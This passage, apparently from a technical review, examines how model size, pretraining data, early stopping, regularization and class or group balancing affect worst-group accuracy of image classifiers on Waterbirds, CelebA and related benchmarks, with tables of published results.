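Average test error fell as the models grew, while worst-group error rose by at least 16 points on Waterbirds and 34 on CelebA. Both increases are well beyond sampling error. The large models did worst on waterbirds on land and on blond men, although they classified all the training examples in these groups correctly.

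With standard training, model size made little difference to the worst group. Worst-group error was above 50% on CelebA at every width and about 44% on Waterbirds, even though the best average errors were 4.6% and 4.2%. On Waterbirds, the best overparameterized model with reweighting had a worst-group error of 42.4%, hardly better than a model without it. Increasing model size removed most of the benefit of reweighting, but it didn't make the classifier much worse than one with standard training.

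Subsampling reversed the trend: larger models then had lower worst-group error and lower average error on both datasets.

### Larger networks without group weights

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied standard training with a wider range of networks. They used ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, VGG networks (an older convolutional design) with 11 to 19 layers, and narrowed versions of ResNet-18 and MobileNet, a network designed for phones. They trained each network until its average training accuracy was close to 100%. They also reshuffled the images between the training, validation and test sets, keeping the group proportions, so their error bars include the variation due to which minority examples end up in training.

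Larger models did not reduce worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of pretrained networks rose steadily with size, and ResNet-152's error was about 18% lower than ResNet-18's. (The paper doesn't specify whether the 18% is relative or in percentage points.) On CelebA, size had no significant effect on the pretrained networks. ResNets trained from random weights didn't improve with size on either dataset.

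Pham and colleagues also repeated the two earlier size sweeps with standard training. On CelebA, worst-group error fell slightly as the ResNet-10 became wider and levelled off near 50%. On Waterbirds, it stayed around 50% with more than 1,000 random features. Sagawa and colleagues had found similar results with the same objective.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, added class balancing, which makes the labels equally common during training but ignores the spurious feature. They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a recent convolutional network, with 3.4 to 87.7 million parameters. All had been pretrained on ImageNet-1k, the standard ImageNet set of about 1.3 million photographs. Worst-group accuracy generally rose with size if they chose a suitable balancing method, and on both image datasets it kept rising after the networks were large enough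 to fit all the training data.

On Waterbirds, the best method was a mixture in which LaBonte and colleagues discarded landbirds until there were twice as many landbirds as waterbirds, then sampled the two classes equally often. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis from the same project, reports that this method's accuracy was 69.2% with the smallest network and 81.1% with the largest. On CelebA, the best method was to discard images of dark-haired people until the classes were the same size, and the largest network reached 74.1%.

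Without class balancing, or with an unsuitable balancing method, larger models had about the same worst-group accuracy as smaller ones, or lower. The largest drops were on a dataset of online comments rather than on images. LaBonte and colleagues also repeated Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiment with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, accuracy rose more with size than in the original experiment. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but didn't change the trend.

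Class balancing doesn't change the minority fraction within each class. On Waterbirds, it raises waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 2.5% of the examples the network sees and lowers landbirds on water from 3.8% to 2.5%, so the two groups together still make up 5%. On CelebA, blond men rise from 0.85% to 2.9% of all examples but remain 5.7% of the blond class. The improvement with model size therefore occurred even though the shortcut was as reliable within each class as it was before balancing.

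### The effect of pretraining at different sizes

Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) varied both model size and pretraining data in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?* They compared vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn which patches to combine, with BiT networks, a family of large ResNets. One version of each network had been pretrained on ImageNet-1k and the other on ImageNet-21k, which has 12.8 million images. The table gives each network's worst-group accuracy after fine-tuning on Waterbirds with standard training.

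| Network | Parameters | ImageNet-1k | ImageNet-21k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, tiny | 5.6 million | 41.8% | 71.7% |
| Transformer, small | 21.8 million | 46.7% | 85.5% |
| Transformer, base | 86.1 million | 44.6% | 89.3% |
| BiT, 50 layers | 23.5 million | 63.5% | 75.1% |
| BiT, 101 layers | 42.5 million | 64.9% | 77.5% |
| BiT, 50 layers, triple width | 211 million | 60.3% | 80.5% |

With the larger pretraining set, worst-group accuracy was 18 points higher for the largest transformer than for the smallest, and 5 points higher for the largest BiT network than for the smallest. With the smaller set, neither family had a clear trend. The additional pretraining data also helped the larger networks more. It raised worst-group accuracy by 45 points for the largest transformer and 30 for the smallest, and by 20 points for the largest BiT network and 12 for the smallest. Some of the transformers'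 gain may come from how the pretraining images were altered, which also differed between their two versions.

A model too small to memorize its training set can still rely on shortcuts. Among the networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the tiny transformer was the only one that failed to fit the Waterbirds training set, with 81.6% training accuracy on the worst group, and it also had the lowest test accuracy. Being too small to memorize helped in the reweighted sweeps, but standard training does little to keep such a model from relying on the background.

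Ghosal and colleagues checked reliance on the background more directly by pasting each bird onto both land and water. Among birds that a network classified correctly, the share whose predicted class stayed the same when the background changed was 77.6% for the tiny transformer, 93.3% for the small one and 93.9% for the base one. Most of the improvement from tiny to small therefore seems to come from less reliance on the background. From small to base, worst-group accuracy rose by almost four points while consistency barely changed, so that gain more likely came from better recognition of the birds themselves.

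The transformer design may matter less than the pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues reached 88.9% on Waterbirds with standard training of a large ConvNeXt, a convolutional network also pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. They found no qualitative difference between transformers and convolutional networks. However, many of their networks had a worst-group accuracy of only about 20% on Waterbirds, and among these, higher average accuracy came with little improvement for the worst group.

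Size can also have the opposite effect in recent large models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) evaluated 194 models that connect images with text. In comparisons where only model size changed, larger models gained an average of 2.6% in ImageNet accuracy but lost 4.2% in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a dataset of cars with more than one shortcut. The size and curation of the training data predicted robustness more reliably than model size did. UrbanCars differs too much from Waterbirds for this finding to overturn the results above, but it is a reason not to extrapolate them.

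### Whether the findings conflict

The apparent contradiction between "larger models are worse" and "larger models are better" mostly disappears when the training conditions are compared.

| Study | Training objective | Starting point | Models that fit all training data | Worst-group accuracy as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Group reweighting | Random weights (CelebA), fixed pretrained features (Waterbirds) | Larger ones | Falls |
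| Sagawa and colleagues | Standard | Same | Larger ones | Poor throughout |
| Sagawa and colleagues | Standard, on equal groups | Same | Larger ones | Rises |
| Pham and colleagues | Standard | Pretrained | All or nearly all | Rises on Waterbirds, flat on CelebA |
| Pham and colleagues | Standard | Random weights | All or nearly all | Flat |
| LaBonte and colleagues | Suitable class balancing | Pretrained | Larger ones | Generally rises |
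| Ghosal and colleagues | Standard | Pretrained on ImageNet-21k | All but the tiny transformer | Rises |

Worst-group accuracy falls as models grow only in the row with group weights, where small models benefit from the weights and large ones don't. LaBonte and colleagues describe the 2020 result as harm from size under standard training with imbalanced classes, but the harm occurred under reweighting, so their description makes the disagreement look larger than it is.

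The size ranges also differ. On CelebA, the best reweighted network had a width of 1. Pham and colleagues' narrowest ResNet-18 had a quarter of the normal width, or 16 channels in its first layers, and could already fit nearly all the training data. Their main experiments therefore left out the small sizes at which reweighted models did well.

The results still disagree on whether larger models do better with standard training on Waterbirds. Pham and colleagues found that pretrained ResNets improved with size, but BiT networks pretrained on ImageNet-1k did not. The ResNets had roughly 11 to 58 million parameters and the BiT networks 23.5 to 211 million, so larger size may help only among smaller networks. Different training recipes could also explain the difference. LaBonte and colleagues' results without class balancing are closer to the BiT result.

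### Steeper, flatter or shifted curves

None of these size sweeps measured a full curve over the minority fraction. A search found no experiments that vary both model size and minority fraction on Waterbirds, CelebA or Colored MNIST, even in recent work on vision transformers and large pretrained encoders.

The subsampling results give two points on the curve for Waterbirds and CelebA. In the full data, the minority fraction is about 5%, and model size made little difference to worst-group accuracy under standard training. When the groups were subsampled to equal size, the minority fraction was 50%, and larger models did better. If only the minority fraction had changed, the curve would be steeper for larger models, because it would start at about the same low accuracy and end higher. But subsampling also shrinks the training set by more than 95% and balances the classes, and either could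 change the effect of model size.

The simulations by Sagawa and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison because they kept the total number of examples fixed. Large reweighted models did better than small ones when the groups were equal in size but worse when minority examples were rare, so model size made the curve steeper here too.

The simplified linear case from the discussion of max-margin classifiers shows how the training objective changes this effect. The large model is the max-margin classifier, with or without reweighting. The small model has no noise values to memorize with and has unlimited training data, so under standard training it matches the best predictor. Under reweighting, its worst-group accuracy is 84% at every minority fraction. At a minority fraction of 10%, the large model scores 42% with either objective, while the small one scores 84% with reweighting and 46% without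 it. Increasing model size at that fraction would therefore greatly reduce worst-group accuracy with reweighting but barely change it with standard training, where the two models' curves separate clearly only at lower fractions. The calculation omits an advantage of large models that appeared in the simulations, where very small models had too few random features to represent the core feature well. This helps explain why larger models did better with equal groups.

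On the original Colored MNIST, size could even remove the threshold at a minority fraction of 25%, where the best rule switches from colour to shape. A network large enough to memorize the training set might instead behave like the memorizing classifier described earlier, which copies labels from similar training digits. The calculated worst-group accuracies are:

| Minority fraction | Best rule | Memorizing classifier |
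|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 0% | 34% |
| 30% | 75% | 45% |
| 50% | 75% | 63% |

With memorization, worst-group accuracy rises gradually with the minority fraction instead of jumping at the threshold. Memorization raises accuracy below the threshold and lowers it above, so larger models could do better or worse on the worst group depending on the minority fraction. Qiao and Low's network came close to the memorizing classifier at this noise level, but they didn't vary its size.

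For pretrained networks, the closest experiment to one that varies both model size and minority share compares two architectures of similar size. Ghosal and colleagues removed increasing numbers of waterbirds on land from the training set, down to five of the original 56, and fine-tuned the small transformer and the 50-layer BiT network, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Worst-group accuracy declined gradually in both, but more steeply in the BiT network, which was close to chance after losing 90% of these images. The transformer, which did better with all 56 images, also had the flatter curve. If larger pretrained networks also do better because they learn more from each counterexample, size would flatten their curves too.

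In another experiment, they used CelebA photographs with grey hair as the label and made women 20% of the grey-haired class. From the smallest to the largest network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, worst-group accuracy rose by 5.5 points for transformers and 2.1 points for BiT networks, well below the gains on Waterbirds at 5%. Size may therefore matter less when counterexamples are common. But the task is different, and the smallest networks already scored about 88%, which left less room to improve.

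Measuring accuracy at a single minority fraction can't show whether a larger model moves the curve up or to the left. The smooth formula fitted to Ghaznavi and colleagues' Waterbirds sweep gives a worst-group accuracy of 71% at a minority fraction of 5%. Suppose a larger network reaches 80% there. If it gains the same nine points everywhere, the curve moves up, and accuracy is 58% at a minority fraction of 1% and 93% at 30%. If it instead needs only 40% as many minority examples to reach the same accuracy, the curve moves left, and accuracy is 62% at 1% and 87% at 30%. The two cases differ by four points at 1%, which is about the sampling error of a single Waterbirds result, and by six points at 30%, so a measurement at 30% would be more informative.

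## How early stopping and regularization change the curve

Researchers can keep even a large network from fitting all of its training set by stopping training early or adding a penalty that keeps its weights small. Both methods are forms of regularization, because they limit how closely a model can fit its training data. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues tested both on Waterbirds and CelebA at the original minority fractions, and found that each raised worst-group accuracy under group DRO and lowered it under standard training.

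### Opposite effects under two objectives

They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50. Training to convergence took 300 epochs (passes over the training set) on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. With early stopping, they trained for one epoch. The weight penalty adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, where $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. $\lambda$ is usually 0.0001, but for the strong penalty they raised it to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA.

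| Dataset and setting | Standard: average, test | Standard: worst group, training | Standard: worst group, test | Group DRO: average, test | Group DRO: worst group, training | Group DRO: worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, to convergence | 97.3% | 100.0% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% | 35.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds, one epoch | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
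| CelebA, to convergence | 94.8% | 99.9% | 41.1% | 94.7% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| CelebA, one epoch | 94.6% | 14.2% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 85.1% | 88.3% |

Most of these differences are far larger than sampling error. The exception is the drop from 41.1% to 37.8% on CelebA, which reflects six more misclassified blond men. Average accuracy stays between 91.8% and 97.4% throughout. On CelebA, standard training with the strong penalty has the highest average accuracy but classifies 37.8% of its worst group correctly.

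The training columns explain the pattern. At convergence, networks trained with either objective fit practically every training image, so no group has a high loss for group DRO to reduce. A network restricted by early stopping or regularization still makes errors on the training images, and the objective determines which groups those errors fall in.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restricted network can reach only two solutions. One relies on the background and classifies 99% of majority and 20% of minority training images correctly. The other relies on the bird and classifies 92% and 85% correctly. When minority examples make up 5% of the training set, the first solution averages about 95% and the second about 92%, so standard training selects the first (treating accuracy as a stand-in for loss). Group DRO selects the second because its worst-group accuracy is 85% rather than 20%.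 An unrestricted network can also reach a third solution that fits every training image, which is the best solution under both objectives.

In the example, standard training would switch to the second solution at a minority fraction of 9.7%, while group DRO would produce it at any fraction. This suggests that regularization makes standard training more sensitive to the minority fraction and group DRO less sensitive. The switch is abrupt because the example has only two solutions. A real network has many in between, so its solution could change gradually.

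Some of the 2019 numbers should be read with caution. With batches of 128 images, one epoch is 38 updates on Waterbirds and 1,272 on CelebA, so the 6.7% comes from a network that had hardly begun to learn. Landbirds make up 77% of the Waterbirds training set, so such a network may classify a waterbird on land as a landbird because of the class sizes as well as the background. For the strong penalty, Sagawa and colleagues also lowered the learning rate to keep training stable, by a factor of 100 on Waterbirds and 10 on CelebA.

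The simplified linear case from the discussion of max-margin classifiers doesn't reproduce the harm that early stopping and strong regularization do to standard training. In that case, a model that cannot memorize does somewhat better on the worst group at a minority fraction of 5%, because it matches the best predictor. On Waterbirds, the best predictor would rely mainly on the bird, and a network trained with a strong penalty or for 38 updates is far from that predictor.

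### Correcting for the size of each group

Even with a strong penalty, small groups generalize worse than large ones. In the penalized group DRO network on Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test images in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's training loss before taking the maximum:

$$\max_g\left\{\text{training loss of group } g + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\},$$

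where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$ and $C$ is a constant that they chose on validation data. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell by 2.9 points on Waterbirds and hardly changed on CelebA.

The correction grows as minority examples become rarer. With $C = 2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the correction is 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land and 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land. If only 1% of waterbirds were on land, that group would have 11 images and a correction of 0.60. The best value of $C$ could also change. At $C = 4$, the correction was already too large on the original data, and the small groups gained at the expense of the large ones.

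### Worst-group accuracy during training

The 2019 results give worst-group accuracy at the first epoch and at convergence. It rose from 6.7% to 60.0% on Waterbirds with standard training and fell from 88.3% to 41.1% on CelebA with group DRO. Later studies recorded accuracy between those two points.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, noticed that worst-group accuracy fell during training on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or not. In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues traced the fall to how the classes were balanced. Upsampling draws examples of the smaller class more often, and upweighting multiplies their loss. Both methods made worst-group accuracy collapse on CelebA and CivilComments until it was no better than without balancing, but not on Waterbirds. Training lasted 20 epochs on CelebA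 and CivilComments and 100 on Waterbirds.

The 2024 study shows the collapse only in plots, but the 2023 study lists worst-group accuracy at the end of training for networks with and without upsampling.

| Dataset | No class balancing | Upsampling |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.4% | 72.6% |
| CelebA | 44.1% | 66.3% |
| CivilComments | 63.8% | 60.2% |

On CelebA, upsampling still had a 22-point advantage here. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of the 2024 runs to training for about three times as long as usual on this dataset. A researcher comparing the two methods would recommend upsampling after a short run but find it useless after a long one.

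Balancing the groups instead of the classes doesn't prevent the collapse if it is done by upsampling or upweighting. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, used true group labels with a ResNet-50 for images and a language model for text. Worst-group accuracy again fell dramatically with both methods on CelebA and CivilComments, and fell slightly with upweighting on Waterbirds. Discarding examples from the larger groups caused no such fall. In their class-balancing experiments, average accuracy differed little between upsampling, upweighting and no balancing, so the average would not have shown the problem.

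LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting on the smallest group. Over 20 epochs on CelebA, class-balanced upsampling uses each image of a blond man about 67 times instead of 20, and group-balanced upsampling would use it nearly 600 times. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because 100 epochs of class-balanced upsampling on Waterbirds use each waterbird image about 215 times, and worst-group accuracy didn't collapse there. CelebA has the larger class imbalance, so class balancing multiplies the weight of a blond person by 3.4 and that of a waterbird by only 2.2. The CelebA runs also had nearly seven times as many updates as the Waterbirds runs.

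These results fit the 2019 findings that group weights lose their effect once a network has fitted every training example, and accuracy then collapses to the level of standard training. The collapse was not complete on Waterbirds in either set of experiments. Group DRO at convergence still led standard training by 17 points on that dataset, although both networks had fitted every training image.

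Most of the drop in worst-group accuracy seems to come from the last layer. Class-balanced upweighting had left some networks with very low worst-group accuracy on CelebA, and Hill and colleagues retrained the last layer of these networks on class-balanced held-out images. This restored worst-group accuracy to about the level of the best class-balanced network, so the features from the earlier layers were still usable.

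The collapse also happens long before training reaches the limit that the max-margin proofs describe. Hill and colleagues compared retrained last layers with the max-margin classifier for the same features and found them still far apart after ten times the usual number of steps. In theory, the worst-case distance shrinks like $\ln\ln t/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, and going from a thousand steps to a million reduces this expression by only a third.

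### Choosing when to stop

Stopping time has a large effect, so the rule for choosing it matters. In their main comparison of methods, Sagawa and colleagues tried three penalty strengths per dataset and kept the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation images. The table compares their test results with those from training to convergence with the default penalty.

| Training | Waterbirds: convergence | Waterbirds: selected | CelebA: convergence | CelebA: selected |
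|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 63.7% | 41.1% | 47.8% |
| Reweighting | n/a | 88.0% | n/a | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 76.9% | 91.4% | 41.1% | 88.9% |

Reweighting here meant drawing each group equally often instead of multiplying losses. Selection added 4 and 7 points to standard training, but 15 and 48 points to group DRO, which also had the group-size correction among its options. Two curves over the minority fraction are therefore comparable only if the researchers chose the stopping point by the same rule. If one study reports the last epoch and another the best epoch, the gap between their curves may come largely from that choice.

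The makeup of the validation set also matters. Like the test set, the Waterbirds validation set is split evenly between backgrounds, so it includes 133 waterbirds on land. If only 5% of its waterbirds were on land, as in the training set, there would be 13. An accuracy of 80% has a sampling error of about ±7 points on 133 images and ±22 points on 13. Sagawa and colleagues warn that model selection would be noisier with a skewed validation set.

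The choice of validation set could change the shape of the curve in a sweep over minority fractions. If the validation set has the same minority fraction as the training set, model selection becomes less reliable as minority examples become rarer, which would lower the left end of the curve. A fixed, balanced validation set avoids this, but then even the run with no minority examples in training uses hundreds of them in validation to decide when to stop.

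Choosing how to balance the classes doesn't always require group labels. In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues compared three criteria for this choice: worst-group accuracy, worst-class accuracy, and a published score that uses no group labels. The first two led to the same choice on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. The third led to a different choice only on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was 1.2 points lower.

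The evidence for selecting models by class accuracy is encouraging, but it comes from choosing among a few balancing methods, not among epochs. Blond men are only 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set. If accuracy on them fell by ten points while accuracy on blond women stayed the same, accuracy on the blond class would fall by only 0.6 points. Class accuracy could therefore barely change when accuracy on blond men starts to collapse.

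Some studies also train on part of the validation set, which can change the minority fraction. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues added half of the Waterbirds validation images to the training set, and worst-group accuracy with standard training rose from 72.4% to 81.6%. The added images are evenly split between backgrounds, so they raise the minority fraction from 5% to 10%. On CelebA, where the validation images have nearly the same mix as the training set, the same step changed worst-group accuracy from 44.1% to 44.5%. The 9.2-point gain on Waterbirds is larger than the 5-point gain that Ghaznavi and colleagues found between 5% and 10%.

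### Finding minority examples without group labels

Stopping time also matters for methods that infer which examples belong to the minority. Just Train Twice stops a first network early, treats the examples it misclassifies as minority examples, and gives them extra weight in a second training run. This approach assumes that the early network relies on the shortcut more than the final one does, and the CivilComments result contradicts that assumption.

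In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues proposed comparing an early network with the final one and selecting the examples on which they disagree most. Suppose the core feature contributes +1 towards the correct label, and the spurious feature contributes +1 in a majority example and −1 in a minority example. If the early network weights the core feature by 1 and the spurious feature by 2, and the final network reverses these weights, a majority example scores 3 under both networks. A minority example scores −1 under the early network and +1 under the final one. The disagreement would be just as large if the two networks' weights were swapped, so it doesn't matter which network relies more on the spurious feature.

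Fine-tuning the last layer on the selected examples gave worst-group accuracies of 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen held-out examples gave 91.1% and 80.2%. The selection therefore added little on Waterbirds, where the held-out images were evenly split between backgrounds. The method still requires an early checkpoint, which the researchers chose using group-labeled validation data.

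In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) blurred every training image and recorded whether the prediction of a fully trained network, rather than an early checkpoint, changed. On Waterbirds, the prediction changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then split each class into images with changed and unchanged predictions, and trained a new network by sampling equally often from the four resulting sets.

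| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.3% | 85.8% |
| Balanced with inferred groups | 80.8% | 88.9% |
| Balanced with true groups | 85.8% | 92.3% |

Training with inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy by 23.5 points, compared with 28.5 points for true group labels, although only 169 of the 462 flagged images were minority examples. The published rates imply that minority images made up about 22% of the draws in the second training run, compared with 5% in standard training and 50% with true groups. This partial correction produced most of the gain, which agrees with the Waterbirds sweep, where the curve is nearly flat above a 20% minority share.

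Kumar's explanation is that networks memorize minority examples individually, which makes their predictions fragile. A simpler possibility is that blurring removes the fine detail of a bird but leaves the background's colour, such as the green of a forest or the blue of a lake. That background supports the correct class in a majority image and the wrong class in a minority image, so predictions would change mostly on minority images even if the network had memorized nothing. Kumar mentions preliminary evidence that the signal is weaker earlier in training, which would favour memorization, but gives no figures.

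The results come from one dataset and one training run per method, and Kumar didn't compare the method with other ways of inferring groups. The method doesn't require choosing a stopping epoch for detection, but it does require choosing a blur size, which Kumar didn't vary. It would probably be less precise at lower minority fractions. If the flagging rates stayed the same at a minority fraction of 1%, only about one in ten flagged images would be a minority example.

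### Minority fraction and stopping time together

Apart from the added validation images, the results on early stopping, weight penalties and collapse each come from a single minority fraction per dataset. Hill and colleagues varied the size of minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of majority groups, but they didn't vary the stopping time. They set the balance separately for the main training and for last-layer retraining, and kept the amount of data in each stage constant. Retraining clearly helped only when its images were better balanced than those used in the main training. The resulting worst-group accuracy was close to that of a network trained from the start at the retraining set's balance.

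In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues also varied the share of worst-group examples in last-layer retraining, again without varying how long the retraining ran. Averaged over two image and two text datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group data produced 67% of the total gain over standard training. On CelebA, that quarter was 23 blond men alongside 161 blond women. Class balancing accounts for part of the early gain, but the curve shows the familiar flattening as more worst-group data is added.

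The curves for the missing combinations can be inferred only tentatively. On Waterbirds with a minority fraction of 5%, stopping standard training after one epoch lowered worst-group accuracy by 53 points. The drop would probably be much smaller with equal groups, because group DRO reached 86.0% in one epoch, so a network can learn to use the bird that quickly. Early stopping should therefore make the curve for standard training steeper. On CelebA, it would likely make the curve for group DRO flatter. At convergence, group DRO did no better than standard training at the original minority fraction, so without early stopping its curve should fall much like the one for standard training.

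The data can't show whether either curve has a jump, or at what minority fraction the steep part would be. Theoretical results on early training and the XOR problem suggest that the steep part moves to lower minority fractions as training continues, but no measurement on Waterbirds or CelebA tests this.

Training time can also vary unintentionally in a sweep and distort the results. In the Waterbirds sweep by Ghaznavi and colleagues, the training set grows from about 1,730 images with no minority examples to about 2,460 when they make up 30% of it. If the number of epochs is the same, the network trained on the largest set receives 42% more updates than the one trained on the smallest. Since longer training raises worst-group accuracy under standard training, the extra updates could account for some of the rise along such a curve.

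Separating the two effects would require little extra computation. Researchers could save and test ten checkpoints from each of six training runs at different minority fractions, then compare the curves at equal numbers of updates without more training runs.
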